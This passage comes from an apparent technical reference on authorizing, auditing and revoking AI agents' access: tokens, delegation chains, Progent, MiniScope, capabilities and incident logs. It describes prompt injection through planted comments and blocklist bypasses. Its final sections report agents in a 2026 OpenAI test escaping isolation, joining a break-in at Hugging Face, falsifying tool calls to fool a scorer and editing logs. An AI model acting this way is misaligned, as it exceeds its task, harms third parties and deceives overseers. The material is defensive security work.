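Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them had an agent with more than one parent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of delegations. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation was correct 35.7% of the time, and revoking within one company was correct 49.0% of the time. VERA was correct every time, but the study used VERA's own rule to define correctness, so the useful results are the other methods' error rates. The researchers used their own workflows, and real deployments may share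 agents more or less often.

VERA's records let a service check the result without asking a central server. With 2,000 agents, a check takes about half a second, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures. A service does this once per revocation rather than at every call. The prototype rejected all 1,860 forged or incomplete records in its tests.

When the two parents grant different permissions, the rule has to be applied to each permission separately, and each permission has to specify whose data it covers. For example, if Alice's project is private and Bob can't open it, Bob's chain shouldn't preserve the summariser's access to it. A platform that starts a separate session for each person mostly avoids this problem, because each session has only one parent.

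| Design | What a recipient can verify | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens | The company's token service issued this token for this transaction and this program | The token service recorded earlier actors correctly and narrowed the scope |
| SAGA | The owner's policy allows this agent to make contact, within a time and request limit | The Provider |
| AIP | Every hop has a valid signature, and none widened the authority | The first signer's key is genuine, and nobody is replaying the token |
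| VERA | Which agents lost their last valid chain | Operators sign truthful records, and news of a revocation arrives |

VERA also assumes that any one chain is enough to give an agent access. A payment agent that needs approval from two people must lose access when either one withdraws approval, and that requires a different formula.

### A sub-agent that outlives its task

Suppose sess-a114, a sub-agent of sess-9f2c, gets a thirty-minute token at 10:04. At 10:05 Alice cancels the triage, and the platform ends sess-9f2c but leaves sess-a114 running. Sess-a114 can keep reading her issues until 10:34. Revoking the parent's token may not help, because Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old and new tokens, so whether the revocation carries over depends on the server.

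Lingering authority is access that remains after the subtask it was granted for has ended. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives each subtask its own short-lived permission and withdraws it when the subtask ends. Alice's platform could do the same by recording each session's parent and ending all the descendants of a cancelled session. The platform can't end anything at the crash company, but the company could follow McGuinness's advice not to issue refresh tokens for delegated access. The sub-agent would then have to return to its own authorization server for a new grant, which that server could refuse.

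Ending the session doesn't undo what it has already started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain available after access to its source has ended, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the sub-agent has queued a large export at the crash company, the export may finish after every token has expired.

A shared agent makes this worse, because VERA's rule lets the summariser keep its access through Bob while Alice's cancelled job is still in its queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates who may continue from whether effects of the withdrawn authority can still arrive. Its protocol requires the summariser to switch explicitly to Bob's chain before doing anything more, and accounts separately for work the summariser had already sent out under Alice's chain.

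## Combining the five identities in an access decision

When the tracker's server receives a call to close issue 4711, it must allow or deny the call based on what it can establish about the five identities. Most of this information arrives in the access token.

### The token, field by field

McGuinness prints the token that Alice's session obtains. With the addresses shortened, it contains these fields:

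| Field | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The authorization server | Who issued the token |
| aud | The tracker's MCP server | Which service should accept it |
| sub | alice@example.com | The principal |
| client_id | agents.example.com/assistant | The registered application, which is none of the five |
| scope | projects.read issues.write | The access Alice approved |
| iat, exp | Two times, 1,800 seconds apart | When the token starts and stops working |
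| cnf | A key's thumbprint | The credential: which key must sign each request |
| act.iss | The platform's attester | Who minted the instance identifier |
| act.sub | …/instances/sess-9f2c | The instance |
| act.sub_profile | ai_agent client_instance | That the actor is an agent |
| act.agent_model | atlas, version 7.3 | Part of the software |

The meaning of "sub" depends on whether the token has an "act" field. If it does, "sub" identifies the principal. When an agent acts for itself, the token has no "act" field and "sub" contains the agent's instance identifier instead. A server that reads only "sub" could therefore look for that instance identifier in its list of employees.

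The "ai_agent" value lets the tracker apply stricter rules, such as asking a person to confirm destructive operations. But the attester decides what counts as an agent, and McGuinness forbids services from treating the label itself as a security guarantee. In the example, the authorization server's policy includes the model and leaves out the platform. The model field is optional, so a tracker that requires a minimum model version needs a rule for tokens without one. The safe choice is to treat them like tokens for an old model.

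No field in the token describes context, because the session received the token before reading any issues. So the harness has to supply a context label with each call.

The scope is also much broader than the triage Alice asked for. McGuinness leaves finer permissions to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for describing access in structured detail. Zhou and Zhang show what can happen without such detail. In their example, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to one person, and the written policy records both limits. The system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To prevent this, they require that

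effects the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

For the tracker, a reviewer can list everything "issues.write" permits and cross out what Alice approved. Another check has to block whatever remains.

### A combined rule

The drafts and papers discussed so far each cover some of the five identities. The following rule, which covers all of them, is this reference's own synthesis and not part of any standard:

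allowed = P ∩ G ∩ S ∩ C, if the instance is live and the proof of possession is valid

allowed = ∅ (nothing), otherwise

P is the set of operations the principal may perform, and G is the set granted for this task. S is the limit for the software, and C is the limit for the context at the moment of the call. An instance is live if neither the platform nor the tracker has ended or blocked it.

Suppose the tracker has six operations: read, comment, label, close, delete and export. Only administrators may delete, and Alice isn't one. Triage doesn't require exporting the whole project. The tracker's security team found that this configuration sometimes quotes private issues in public comments, so it may not comment. Before the session reads anything from outside, the sets are:

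P = {read, comment, label, close, export}

G = {read, comment, label, close}

S = {read, label, close, export}

C = {read, comment, label, close, delete, export}

allowed = {read, label, close}

Then the assistant opens the stranger's comment, which makes its context untrusted. The owner allows only reading and labelling in an untrusted context, since a wrong label is easy to fix. C therefore shrinks to {read, label}, and the session can no longer close issues.

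An intersection gives each party a veto. The tracker's administrators control P, Alice controls G within P, and the security team controls S. None of them can widen another's limit. A union would allow the payroll leak again, because an action would need to be in only one of the sets.

The instance and the credential work differently because each check can only pass or fail. An older model may be safe enough to read issues, but a request signed with the wrong key may come from a thief, so it should be refused even read access.

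Alice's approval can change some of these limits. If the platform shows her the exact closure and she accepts it, that one call can go ahead despite the untrusted context, because she has made the decision that the stranger might have influenced. She can also widen G, but not beyond P. She can't change S, which belongs to the tracker's owner. The approval must cover the exact call she saw. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties the approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and executes only the matching operation.

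The operations in the sets can be more specific than "close". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five kinds of limit: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. "Close issue 4711" is an argument-level permission, and G could consist entirely of such permissions.

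An intersection applies to one call at a time, so it doesn't prevent harm that arises from a combination of calls. Reading customer records and sending email outside the company may each be fine, but a session that does both could leak the records. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* addresses this with a comparable design that combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier for the task's context, and a list of forbidden combinations. Enforcing such a list requires a record of what each session has already done.

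### Testing one identity at a time

A reviewer can check an implementation by taking a request that should succeed and changing one identity. The baseline request is a call from sess-9f2c to close issue 4711, with the sets above, before the session has read anything untrusted.

| What changes | Expected decision on closing 4711 | What it reveals if the issue closes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allow | Nothing is wrong |
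| Software: the token names atlas 6.9 | Refuse, but still allow reading | The tracker ignores the model field |
| Instance: the owner has blocked sess-9f2c | Refuse everything | The block never reached the server that checks tokens, or applies to some other identifier |
| Context: the session has read the stranger's comment | Refuse or ask Alice, but still allow labelling | The system checks context only when it issues the token, or loses the label on the way |
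| Credential: a copied token arrives with a proof from another key | Refuse everything | The tracker treats a sender-constrained token as a bearer token |
| Principal: the token names Bob, who may only read and comment | Refuse, but still allow reading | The server uses the agent's permissions instead of the user's |

The tests should run on a throwaway project, with these steps:

1. Record the request that the harness sends in the baseline case, and confirm that the issue closes.
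2. Reopen the issue, change one identity and send the request again. Sign a fresh proof each time, because the tracker may refuse a reused one for that reason alone.
3. Look at the issue as well as the reply, since a server can return an error after it has made the change.
4. Try an operation that should still work.

The reviewer shouldn't ask the model to attempt the forbidden call, because a well-trained model may decline and so hide a missing check. For the context test, the reviewer can replace the model with a short script that reads the comment and then always outputs the call to close the issue. The harness still computes the label, so the test covers the real check.

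Step 4 matters because a system that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table. After blocking sess-9f2c, the reviewer should confirm that another session on the same platform still works. If it doesn't, the block probably applies to the client_id. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delay alongside blocked attacks. The reviewer should also remove the model field and the context label separately. If a tracker refuses version 6.9 but accepts a token with no version, anyone can avoid the rule by leaving out the version.

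Many agents would probably fail several of these tests unless the services behind them do their own checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks that let developers choose which tools an agent has but by default do not authorize each call. So an assistant with the close_issue tool could call it for any issue and any user.

### Where to check

No single component has all the information the rule needs.

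| Place | What it is well placed to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The grant, the instance's signed statement and its software, when it issues the token | Everything that happens afterwards |
| Harness, or a proxy between the agent and its tools | Context and the arguments of each call | Actions that don't go through it |
| Tracker | The user's current permissions, the key, and the state of the issue | What else the session has read |
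| Operating system or network | Files, processes and connections, whatever program uses them | Why the agent wants them |

The tracker should make the final decision because it is the last place that can stop the change. It relies on the harness for the context label. If the tracker can't accept labels, the harness has to enforce C itself before sending the call.

A harness can make this decision with little extra code. Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, triggers an event before each tool call, and a program that handles the event can block the call and send the model a reason. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) builds its access checks on this event without changing Pi's internals. Rashidi cites a similar design, the Open Agent Passport, which checks a fixed policy before each call. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised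 the checking software.

Checking access at the tool call is unreliable when one tool can do almost anything. Pi's "bash" tool takes a command as a single string, and there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub and then ran each candidate in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Controlling a call's effects is safer. Zhou and Zhang cite ceLLMate, which checks a browser agent's web requests instead of its clicks, and AgentBound, which confines the processes that run MCP servers.

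### When a decision becomes outdated

Suppose the assistant decides, using only trusted text, that issue 4711 duplicates issue 4702. The harness approves the closure and queues the call. Before the tracker processes it, Bob edits 4711 to describe a different bug. Every check was correct when it ran, but the tracker closes 4711 even though it is no longer a duplicate.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Rashidi uses the same term for the Claude Code flaw that let a project's code run too early. For the tracker, the remedy is to include the issue's version in the call and close the issue only if that version is still current. ZTAC, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, handles a related case. It identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then checks during the operation that the request reaches that object.

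Attenuation doesn't preserve an overall limit shared between agents. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, but two agents each have permission to buy one. To enforce the user's limit, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that the second agent can't reserve another.

A retry after a timeout can also buy the item twice. To prevent this, the client usually sends the same operation number with every attempt, and the service ignores repeats. This protection can fail with agents, because after a timeout the model may make a new plan that splits the order or uses another shop, and the new calls won't have the old number. Until someone finds out what happened to the first attempt, the system should count the item as bought.

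If the tracker verifies only the token's signature, it can also accept a token for up to thirty minutes after the authorization server has revoked it. The tracker can check the token's status with the authorization server on every call (introspection, in OAuth), but each call then takes longer and fails if that server is down. A reasonable compromise is to check with the server before closing an issue and rely on the signature when reading one.

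A session can retain authority it no longer needs even when each access decision is correct and current. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a grant.

### Progent narrows the grant as the task unfolds

G is the hardest set to write. Administrators can define P and S in advance, but every task needs its own grant, and the agent often discovers what a task requires only after starting it.

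Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the grant and an ordinary program enforce it. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool for particular arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email:

1. From the user's request alone, the policy model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email.
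2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages.
3. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. It does, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the Slack name. The policy model now limits posting to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
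5. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the policy model into adding a rule for sending email, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

Between approvals, each new policy can only keep or shrink the set of allowed calls. If A(Pᵢ) is the set that policy Pᵢ allows, then A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃), and so on. This guarantee holds even if the policy model misbehaves.

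On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This in effect switched off the solver's protection, so the results measure how good the policy model's rules were. The first policy, with no updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer wouldn't have much to approve.

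*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people write badly, and that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem if someone is willing to refuse such an update, but it can't help if the initial policy is too broad. In most of the failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a similar name and description to a useful one, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

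Progent also can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission, such as text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

### MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. From a service's documentation, MiniScope collects the methods that each scope permits, and ranks one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more. It then handles a request as follows:

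1. The agent submits a plan listing the methods it intends to call.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. By default, a scope costs as much as the number of methods it permits.
3. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, the user can allow them always, once or for this session, or refuse.
4. The agent gets a session token. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes.

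The solver is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy. Suppose a plan needs methods a and b. Scope X permits a and one other method, scope Y permits b and three others, and scope Z permits a, b and three others. Choosing the smallest scope for each method gives X and Y, which together permit six methods, but Z alone covers the plan and permits only five.

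If Y permitted one fewer method, both choices would permit five methods, and neither would contain the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Measuring a set by its number of methods also gives deleting an email the same weight as reading one. Operators can change the weights, but then somebody has to decide how many reads a deletion is worth.

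Using generated requests for ten real applications, Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models asked to choose the scopes. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The solver and checker added 1–6% to the running time.

The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its scopes permitted 50 methods, including ones that modify and delete email, when 32 would have been enough. This is probably the study's most useful result, because any operator can repeat the comparison with their own connectors.

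In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The study didn't measure attacks. MiniScope isn't designed to stop a misled agent from using a permitted method on the wrong object, so an assistant allowed to send messages could send one to the attacker. Progent's rules on arguments would help prevent this.

Both systems compute G after the agent has decided how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should start earlier, with the choice of plan. Their example is a report that an agent could prepare either from approved records on the user's machine or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. A perfect solver would grant the second plan only the access it needs, but that is still more than the task needs. They suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan within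 its current grant and ask for more access only if it finds none.

### The case for capabilities

Under the combined rule, the system identifies who is asking and then determines what they may do. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue for a different foundation, in which an unforgeable reference to an object also carries the authority to use it. Such a reference is a capability, which is what Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler.

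With an access control list, a program names a file, and the system looks up whether the program's user may open it. The program never chooses which of its permissions to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and compare it to doors that open automatically for anyone allowed through. Problems arise when one party supplies the name and another supplies the permission, as in the confused deputy case. A capability prevents this by combining the name and the permission.

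For the tracker, Alice could give the assistant a reference to each issue it should triage. A stranger's comment may contain the text "issue 4650", but that text isn't a reference, so the assistant can't act on the issue unless Alice gave it one.

Capabilities also suit software that runs in many copies. Access control lists must name every subject on them, so in practice they name accounts, which change slowly. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects, whereas every capability system did. The "act.sub" field partly addresses this limitation, since the tracker reads the instance from the token and doesn't need it listed beforehand.

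Alice can revoke a capability, contrary to a common objection. Miller and colleagues explain that she can give the assistant a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the issue. When she tells the forwarder to stop, the assistant still has the reference, but neither it nor anyone it gave the reference to can use it to reach the issue.

These arguments are strongest inside one operating system or programming language, which can keep references separate from ordinary data. Across the internet, a capability is usually a string of characters. Miller and colleagues call this "capabilities as keys" and accept that people can copy and share the keys without restriction. A macaroon or a signed token works this way, so it still needs an expiry time and preferably a key binding. An agent can also leak a capability that enters the model's context, because the model can repeat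 it in its output.

CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String*, keeps authority in the harness. Before the agent reads any text from the code repository, the harness uses a prediction of what the task needs to set a ceiling on authority for the whole task. A sub-agent can receive only authority that falls within that ceiling.

Capabilities don't solve the problem of context. If the assistant holds references for closing both 4711 and 4712, a planted comment can still cause it to close the wrong one. Miller and colleagues say a program has to keep each authority tied to its purpose. This is hard to guarantee when a language model chooses among the references.

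| Identity | Needed to decide on a call made with a capability? | Needed in the audit log? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | No | Yes, to find other agents with the same fault |
| Instance | No | Yes, to find out which copy used the reference |
| Context | Yes, to limit what a misled agent does with the references it holds | Yes, to explain why it acted |
| Credential | Yes, because the reference is the credential | Yes, to trace who passed the reference to whom |
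| Principal | No, although the tracker had to identify Alice before giving her the first reference | Yes, to show whose authority the agent used |

A deployment can combine the two approaches. The authorization server applies P, G and S once, when it creates a reference that permits closing issue 4711, and binds that reference to the session's key. On each call, the tracker checks the reference and its key, the context label, and whether the owner has withdrawn the reference. It no longer has to work out what Alice, her assistant and atlas 7.3 may do together. The tracker should still log all three, because a valid reference shows only that its holder was allowed to close the issue.

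## Attributing actions and revoking access after an incident

Suppose Alice finds that nine issues she wanted open have been closed. The tracker accepted the calls that closed them, so its checks must have passed. Someone has to work out from the logs what happened and decide what to shut off so that it doesn't happen again.

### What the log has to record

| Identity | What to record | What an investigator can't answer without it |
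|---|---|---|
| Software | The configuration hash, the hash of each part, and the model's name and version | Which other agents have the same fault? |
| Instance | The session's identifier, who attested it, and which session started or copied it | Which copy did this, and can we stop it alone? |
| Context | What the session had read, when, from where and with which label, plus any notes it loaded or saved | Why did it do this, and where else has that text gone? |
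| Credential | The token's serial number, the key's thumbprint and the network address | Did the session send this request, or did someone with a copy of its token? |
| Principal | The user, the grant, and who approved it | Whose authority did the agent use, and had that person agreed? |

Here is an invented record for one of the nine closures, on a platform that logs context labels but doesn't yet act on them:

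```
time:        10:43:07
request:     r-58127
action:      close issue 4711 (allowed)
software:    configuration d13b67, atlas 7.3
instance:    sess-9f2c, no parent
context:     untrusted since 10:42:51 (comment 88 on issue 4711)
credential:  token t-3e90, key 0ZcO...
principal:   alice@example.com, grant g-17
```

Only the context line explains the closure.

No single party can write this record, because the tracker has the token, the key and the request, the platform's harness has the context and the configuration, and the authorization server has the grant. The harness can make the logs easy to join by sending a request number that the tracker also logs. Otherwise, an investigator has to match entries by time, which isn't feasible when a platform sends a hundred calls a second. All three should also log refusals, because six forbidden calls followed by one that worked in the same session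 probably didn't result from confusion about a single issue.

### The 80,000 records, with and without the instance

In McGuinness's hypothetical theft of 80,000 customer records, a vendor's planning agent makes the call at 14:32 on Alice's behalf, and monitoring software detects the theft hours later.

The log records only the client_id and the user, so the company has to ask the vendor which copy made the call. In McGuinness's imagined conversation, the vendor can't tell either and spends days investigating. It could cut off this one customer, but only through a coordinated replacement of credentials.

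If the token also identifies the instance and its parent, the company can reconstruct the sequence:

- At 14:25, session planner-7f3c starts a sub-agent, search-sub-92ae.
- At 14:30, the vendor's attester signs a statement for the sub-agent.
- At 14:32, the sub-agent takes the records.

The vendor would have to get the times of the first two events from its own records, because the actor entries in McGuinness's example tokens contain no times. The vendor can now revoke the sub-agent's attestation, invalidate its key and check any other sub-agents that planner-7f3c started around then. McGuinness would leave the parent and the other sub-agents running.

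Revoking only the sub-agent's access is safe only if the trouble began there. If the parent, planner-7f3c, read a hostile document at 14:20 and passed its instructions on in the task description, the parent may start another sub-agent and try again. If the sub-agent found the document by itself at 14:31, the parent may be fine. The chain of actors is the same in both cases, so the vendor needs the context log to tell them apart, and should pause the parent until someone has read the log.

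### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What went wrong | Remedy | What happens with the wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty system prompt or a vulnerable version | Withdraw that configuration and end the sessions running it | Stopping one session leaves every other copy with the same fault |
| One session stuck in a loop | Stop that session and its sub-agents | Disabling the client_id cuts off all the platform's customers |
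| Hostile text in a conversation or a saved note | Discard the conversation, delete the note and remove the text at its source | Replacing the key gives the misled agent a new key |
| A stolen token or key | Revoke it and replace whatever secret the thief could use to get another | Clearing the agent's memory doesn't affect the thief |
| A user who has left, or never agreed | End the grant, including any refresh tokens | Stopping the session lets the platform start another under the same grant |

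The third row is the easiest to get wrong because most security teams start by replacing credentials. For example, the assistant saves the planted comment as a note on Monday. On Tuesday, the platform's operators notice unexplained closures, suspect a stolen token, revoke it and give the assistant a new one. The next session loads the note at 10:05 and closes more issues. Its requests carry a valid new token and a correct signature, so the log now shows less reason for suspicion than it did before the token was replaced.

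If the comment is still in the tracker, the platform should delete it along with the note, since the next session to open the issue would otherwise read the comment again. The platform should also look for other sessions that loaded the note, and for notes that those sessions then saved.

When the cause is unclear, blocking the instance is a good first step because it is quick, affects one job and is easy to undo. The platform should save a copy of the conversation and notes before it ends the session. Many systems delete a session's working data when it closes, which would destroy the evidence needed to choose the next remedy.

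The profile McGuinness drafted makes it possible to block one instance. The tracker reports the session's identifier to the platform, which ends the session. The authorization server revokes the access tied to that combination of attester and session identifier. The platform's registration and other sessions are unaffected.

### How long access survives revocation

Ending a session doesn't cancel the tokens it holds. In McGuinness's example, the attester's signed statement is valid for 300 seconds and the access token for 1,800.

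Take the worst case, in which an attacker has copied the session's key, a grant that it hasn't used yet, and a statement that the attester signed a moment ago. The platform ends the session and the attester stops issuing statements for it, but nobody tells the authorization server. Just before the statement expires, the attacker trades it for a token:

300 s + 1,800 s = 2,100 s, or 35 minutes

If the authorization server also revokes the session, it will refuse the statement. But a token it issued just before the revocation still works for up to 1,800 seconds at any service that checks only the signature and expiry time.

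A live check (introspection) on every call can shorten this.

| Who acts on the revocation | Longest remaining access without a live check | Longest remaining access with a live check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attester | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| The attester and the authorization server | 30 minutes | Until the next call |
| The tracker, by blocking the session itself | Until the next call, at this tracker only | The same |

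Teams that use live checks can easily miss the problem in the first row. The tracker checks the token with the authorization server, but if nobody has recorded the revocation there, the server will keep reporting the token as valid. If the tracker caches results for 60 seconds to reduce the load, revocation in the second row can take up to a minute to take effect, rather than applying on the "next call".

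Refresh tokens can make access last much longer, because the server may renew it without a new statement. If only the attester has acted and the session has an eight-hour refresh token, access could last eight and a half hours. Sub-agents have their own tokens, so each needs its own block.

None of these delays would have mattered in the theft of the customer records, because the records were taken in one call and the company found out hours later. A limit on how many records one call can return would have done more than instant revocation, which mainly helps against harm that takes many calls.

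### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages in a software repository they all used. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

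Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR states that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions.

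| Identity | What the investigators established | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few ran something else |
| Instance | Which agent wrote nearly every message they sampled | What some agents did in periods missing from their transcripts |
| Context | What the agents had read and how they reasoned about it | Whether every recorded action was real |
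| Credential | One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others | Which agent was behind a given use of them, unless a transcript shows it |
| Principal | OpenAI had started the agents on test tasks, and the break-in was outside those tasks | How far agents took assignments from other agents as instructions |

The agents chose their own names on the board, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's name. To test whether they could still attribute messages, the researchers picked 100 at random, excluding file transfers, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but couldn't identify an author for the remaining one.

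In an earlier, much less successful attempt, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later checked a sample of messages about the attack, it could trace only about a quarter of them to an author in that set. The later collection added every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that mentioned the message board. A company investigating its own agents should probably collect every session that touched the shared channel, because a search for suspicious activity misses most of the participants.

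Finding the author of a message doesn't always show where an action came from. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator. A log that recorded only the last agent to act would not have shown the coordinator's role.

The researchers also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. On about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings. A timestamp on every action would have made this work unnecessary.

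The transcripts were also incomplete. When the system reset an agent's container, the agent's recent history disappeared from its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Some agents also edited log files inside their own containers. This didn't affect the transcripts, which a separate system recorded. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach protects existing entries, but an agent that controls the machine running a command can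 still send the log a false result. The service that the command contacts should therefore keep its own record.

The researchers had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, even though it was one of the two models involved in the break-in. They noticed no deliberate deception in its work but weren't confident that they would have noticed it.

On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the board's traffic. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but nothing tied that name to a particular agent. An attester could have done so. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking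 the signature.

### What each remedy stopped

Agents had been leaving messages in the repository in June as well. After their activity caused an outage, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given them administrator access and moved to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day, and by 8 July new agents were exchanging messages again. They hadn't read the old ones, but they had similar tasks, many of them impossible, and the repository still let its users see one another's entries. Erasing the messages had no lasting effect while the same software and shared channel were still in place.

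Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped by then, most at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine. Revoking the credentials ended only the agents' access to Hugging Face. According to a talk by OpenAI that METR cites, agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. One agent whose token for another service had expired considered making a new one, then decided to wait. Revocation has to remove an agent's means of getting new credentials as well as the credentials it already has.

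OpenAI later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a software remedy, and the only one of these remedies that covered every copy of the model at once.

### Traceability and privacy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, makes traceable identity one of its ten principles for managing agents. It recommends unique, verifiable identifiers so that services can check whom they are dealing with, investigators can attribute actions afterwards, and operators can step in when an agent malfunctions. The July incident supports the last two reasons, since OpenAI's researchers had to reconstruct afterwards what they could have read immediately from an identifier on each message.

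The same identifiers let services such as Alice's tracker, pharmacy and bank match their records of her, even within one session. McGuinness points out that software details leak information too, because a service that sees the model's version in every token can work out when the platform upgrades. The draft therefore tells authorization servers to pass on only what their policy requires, and never the raw evidence about the machine.

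Short sessions limit how much activity one identifier can link. The authorization server could limit this further by giving each service a different identifier for the same session and keeping the list that connects them. The pharmacy and the bank then couldn't match their records by identifier, but an investigator with a good reason could ask for the connection. The profile doesn't provide for this, and it would slow the response to an emergency, because a tracker that blocked a session couldn't simply send its identifier to other services, which would have different identifiers for that session.

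The context log is a bigger privacy risk than any identifier because it contains Alice's messages and the phone number Bob recorded in issue 4650. A platform could keep the labels, times and sources for years and delete the full text much sooner, but it is hard to decide how soon. The Drift attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before taking customer data, so a company that kept full text for only thirty days would have lost the beginning of such an incident. Many of the messages in the OpenAI case were also unintelligible without the surrounding transcript. Keeping the full text for several months, encrypted and open only to investigators, is a reasonable compromise for an agent at work. A much shorter period would be easier to defend for a personal assistant that handles someone's health and money, though some incidents would then go unexplained.

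### Who did it and who is responsible

Investigators can use a good log to establish that sess-9f2c closed issue 4711 with its own key and under Alice's authority, sixteen seconds after reading a stranger's comment, but not to decide who should pay for the damage. The stranger wrote the comment, the platform ran an assistant that obeyed it, the tracker's owner let the assistant close issues based on public comments, and Alice approved broader access than triage needed. Which of them is liable depends on their contracts, what each could have foreseen and local law.

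Alice's name in the "sub" field means that the agent used her permissions. It is especially easy to misread this as "Alice did this" and accuse her of something the agent did. Impersonation tokens make this mistake more likely.

In the investigation at OpenAI, METR identified the models and traced messages to individual agents. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans to fix them, both of which would matter a great deal in deciding whether OpenAI had been careless.

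In a dispute, the platform may be both a possible defendant and the keeper of the best evidence. It can make its log harder to alter by chaining the records, so that each hash covers the one before:

hₙ = SHA-256( hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ )

If the platform sends the latest hash to the tracker every hour, changing an old record later will produce hashes that don't match the tracker's copies. The chain doesn't show that a record was true when the platform wrote it, so Alice's lawyer would still want to compare the record with the tracker's own log.
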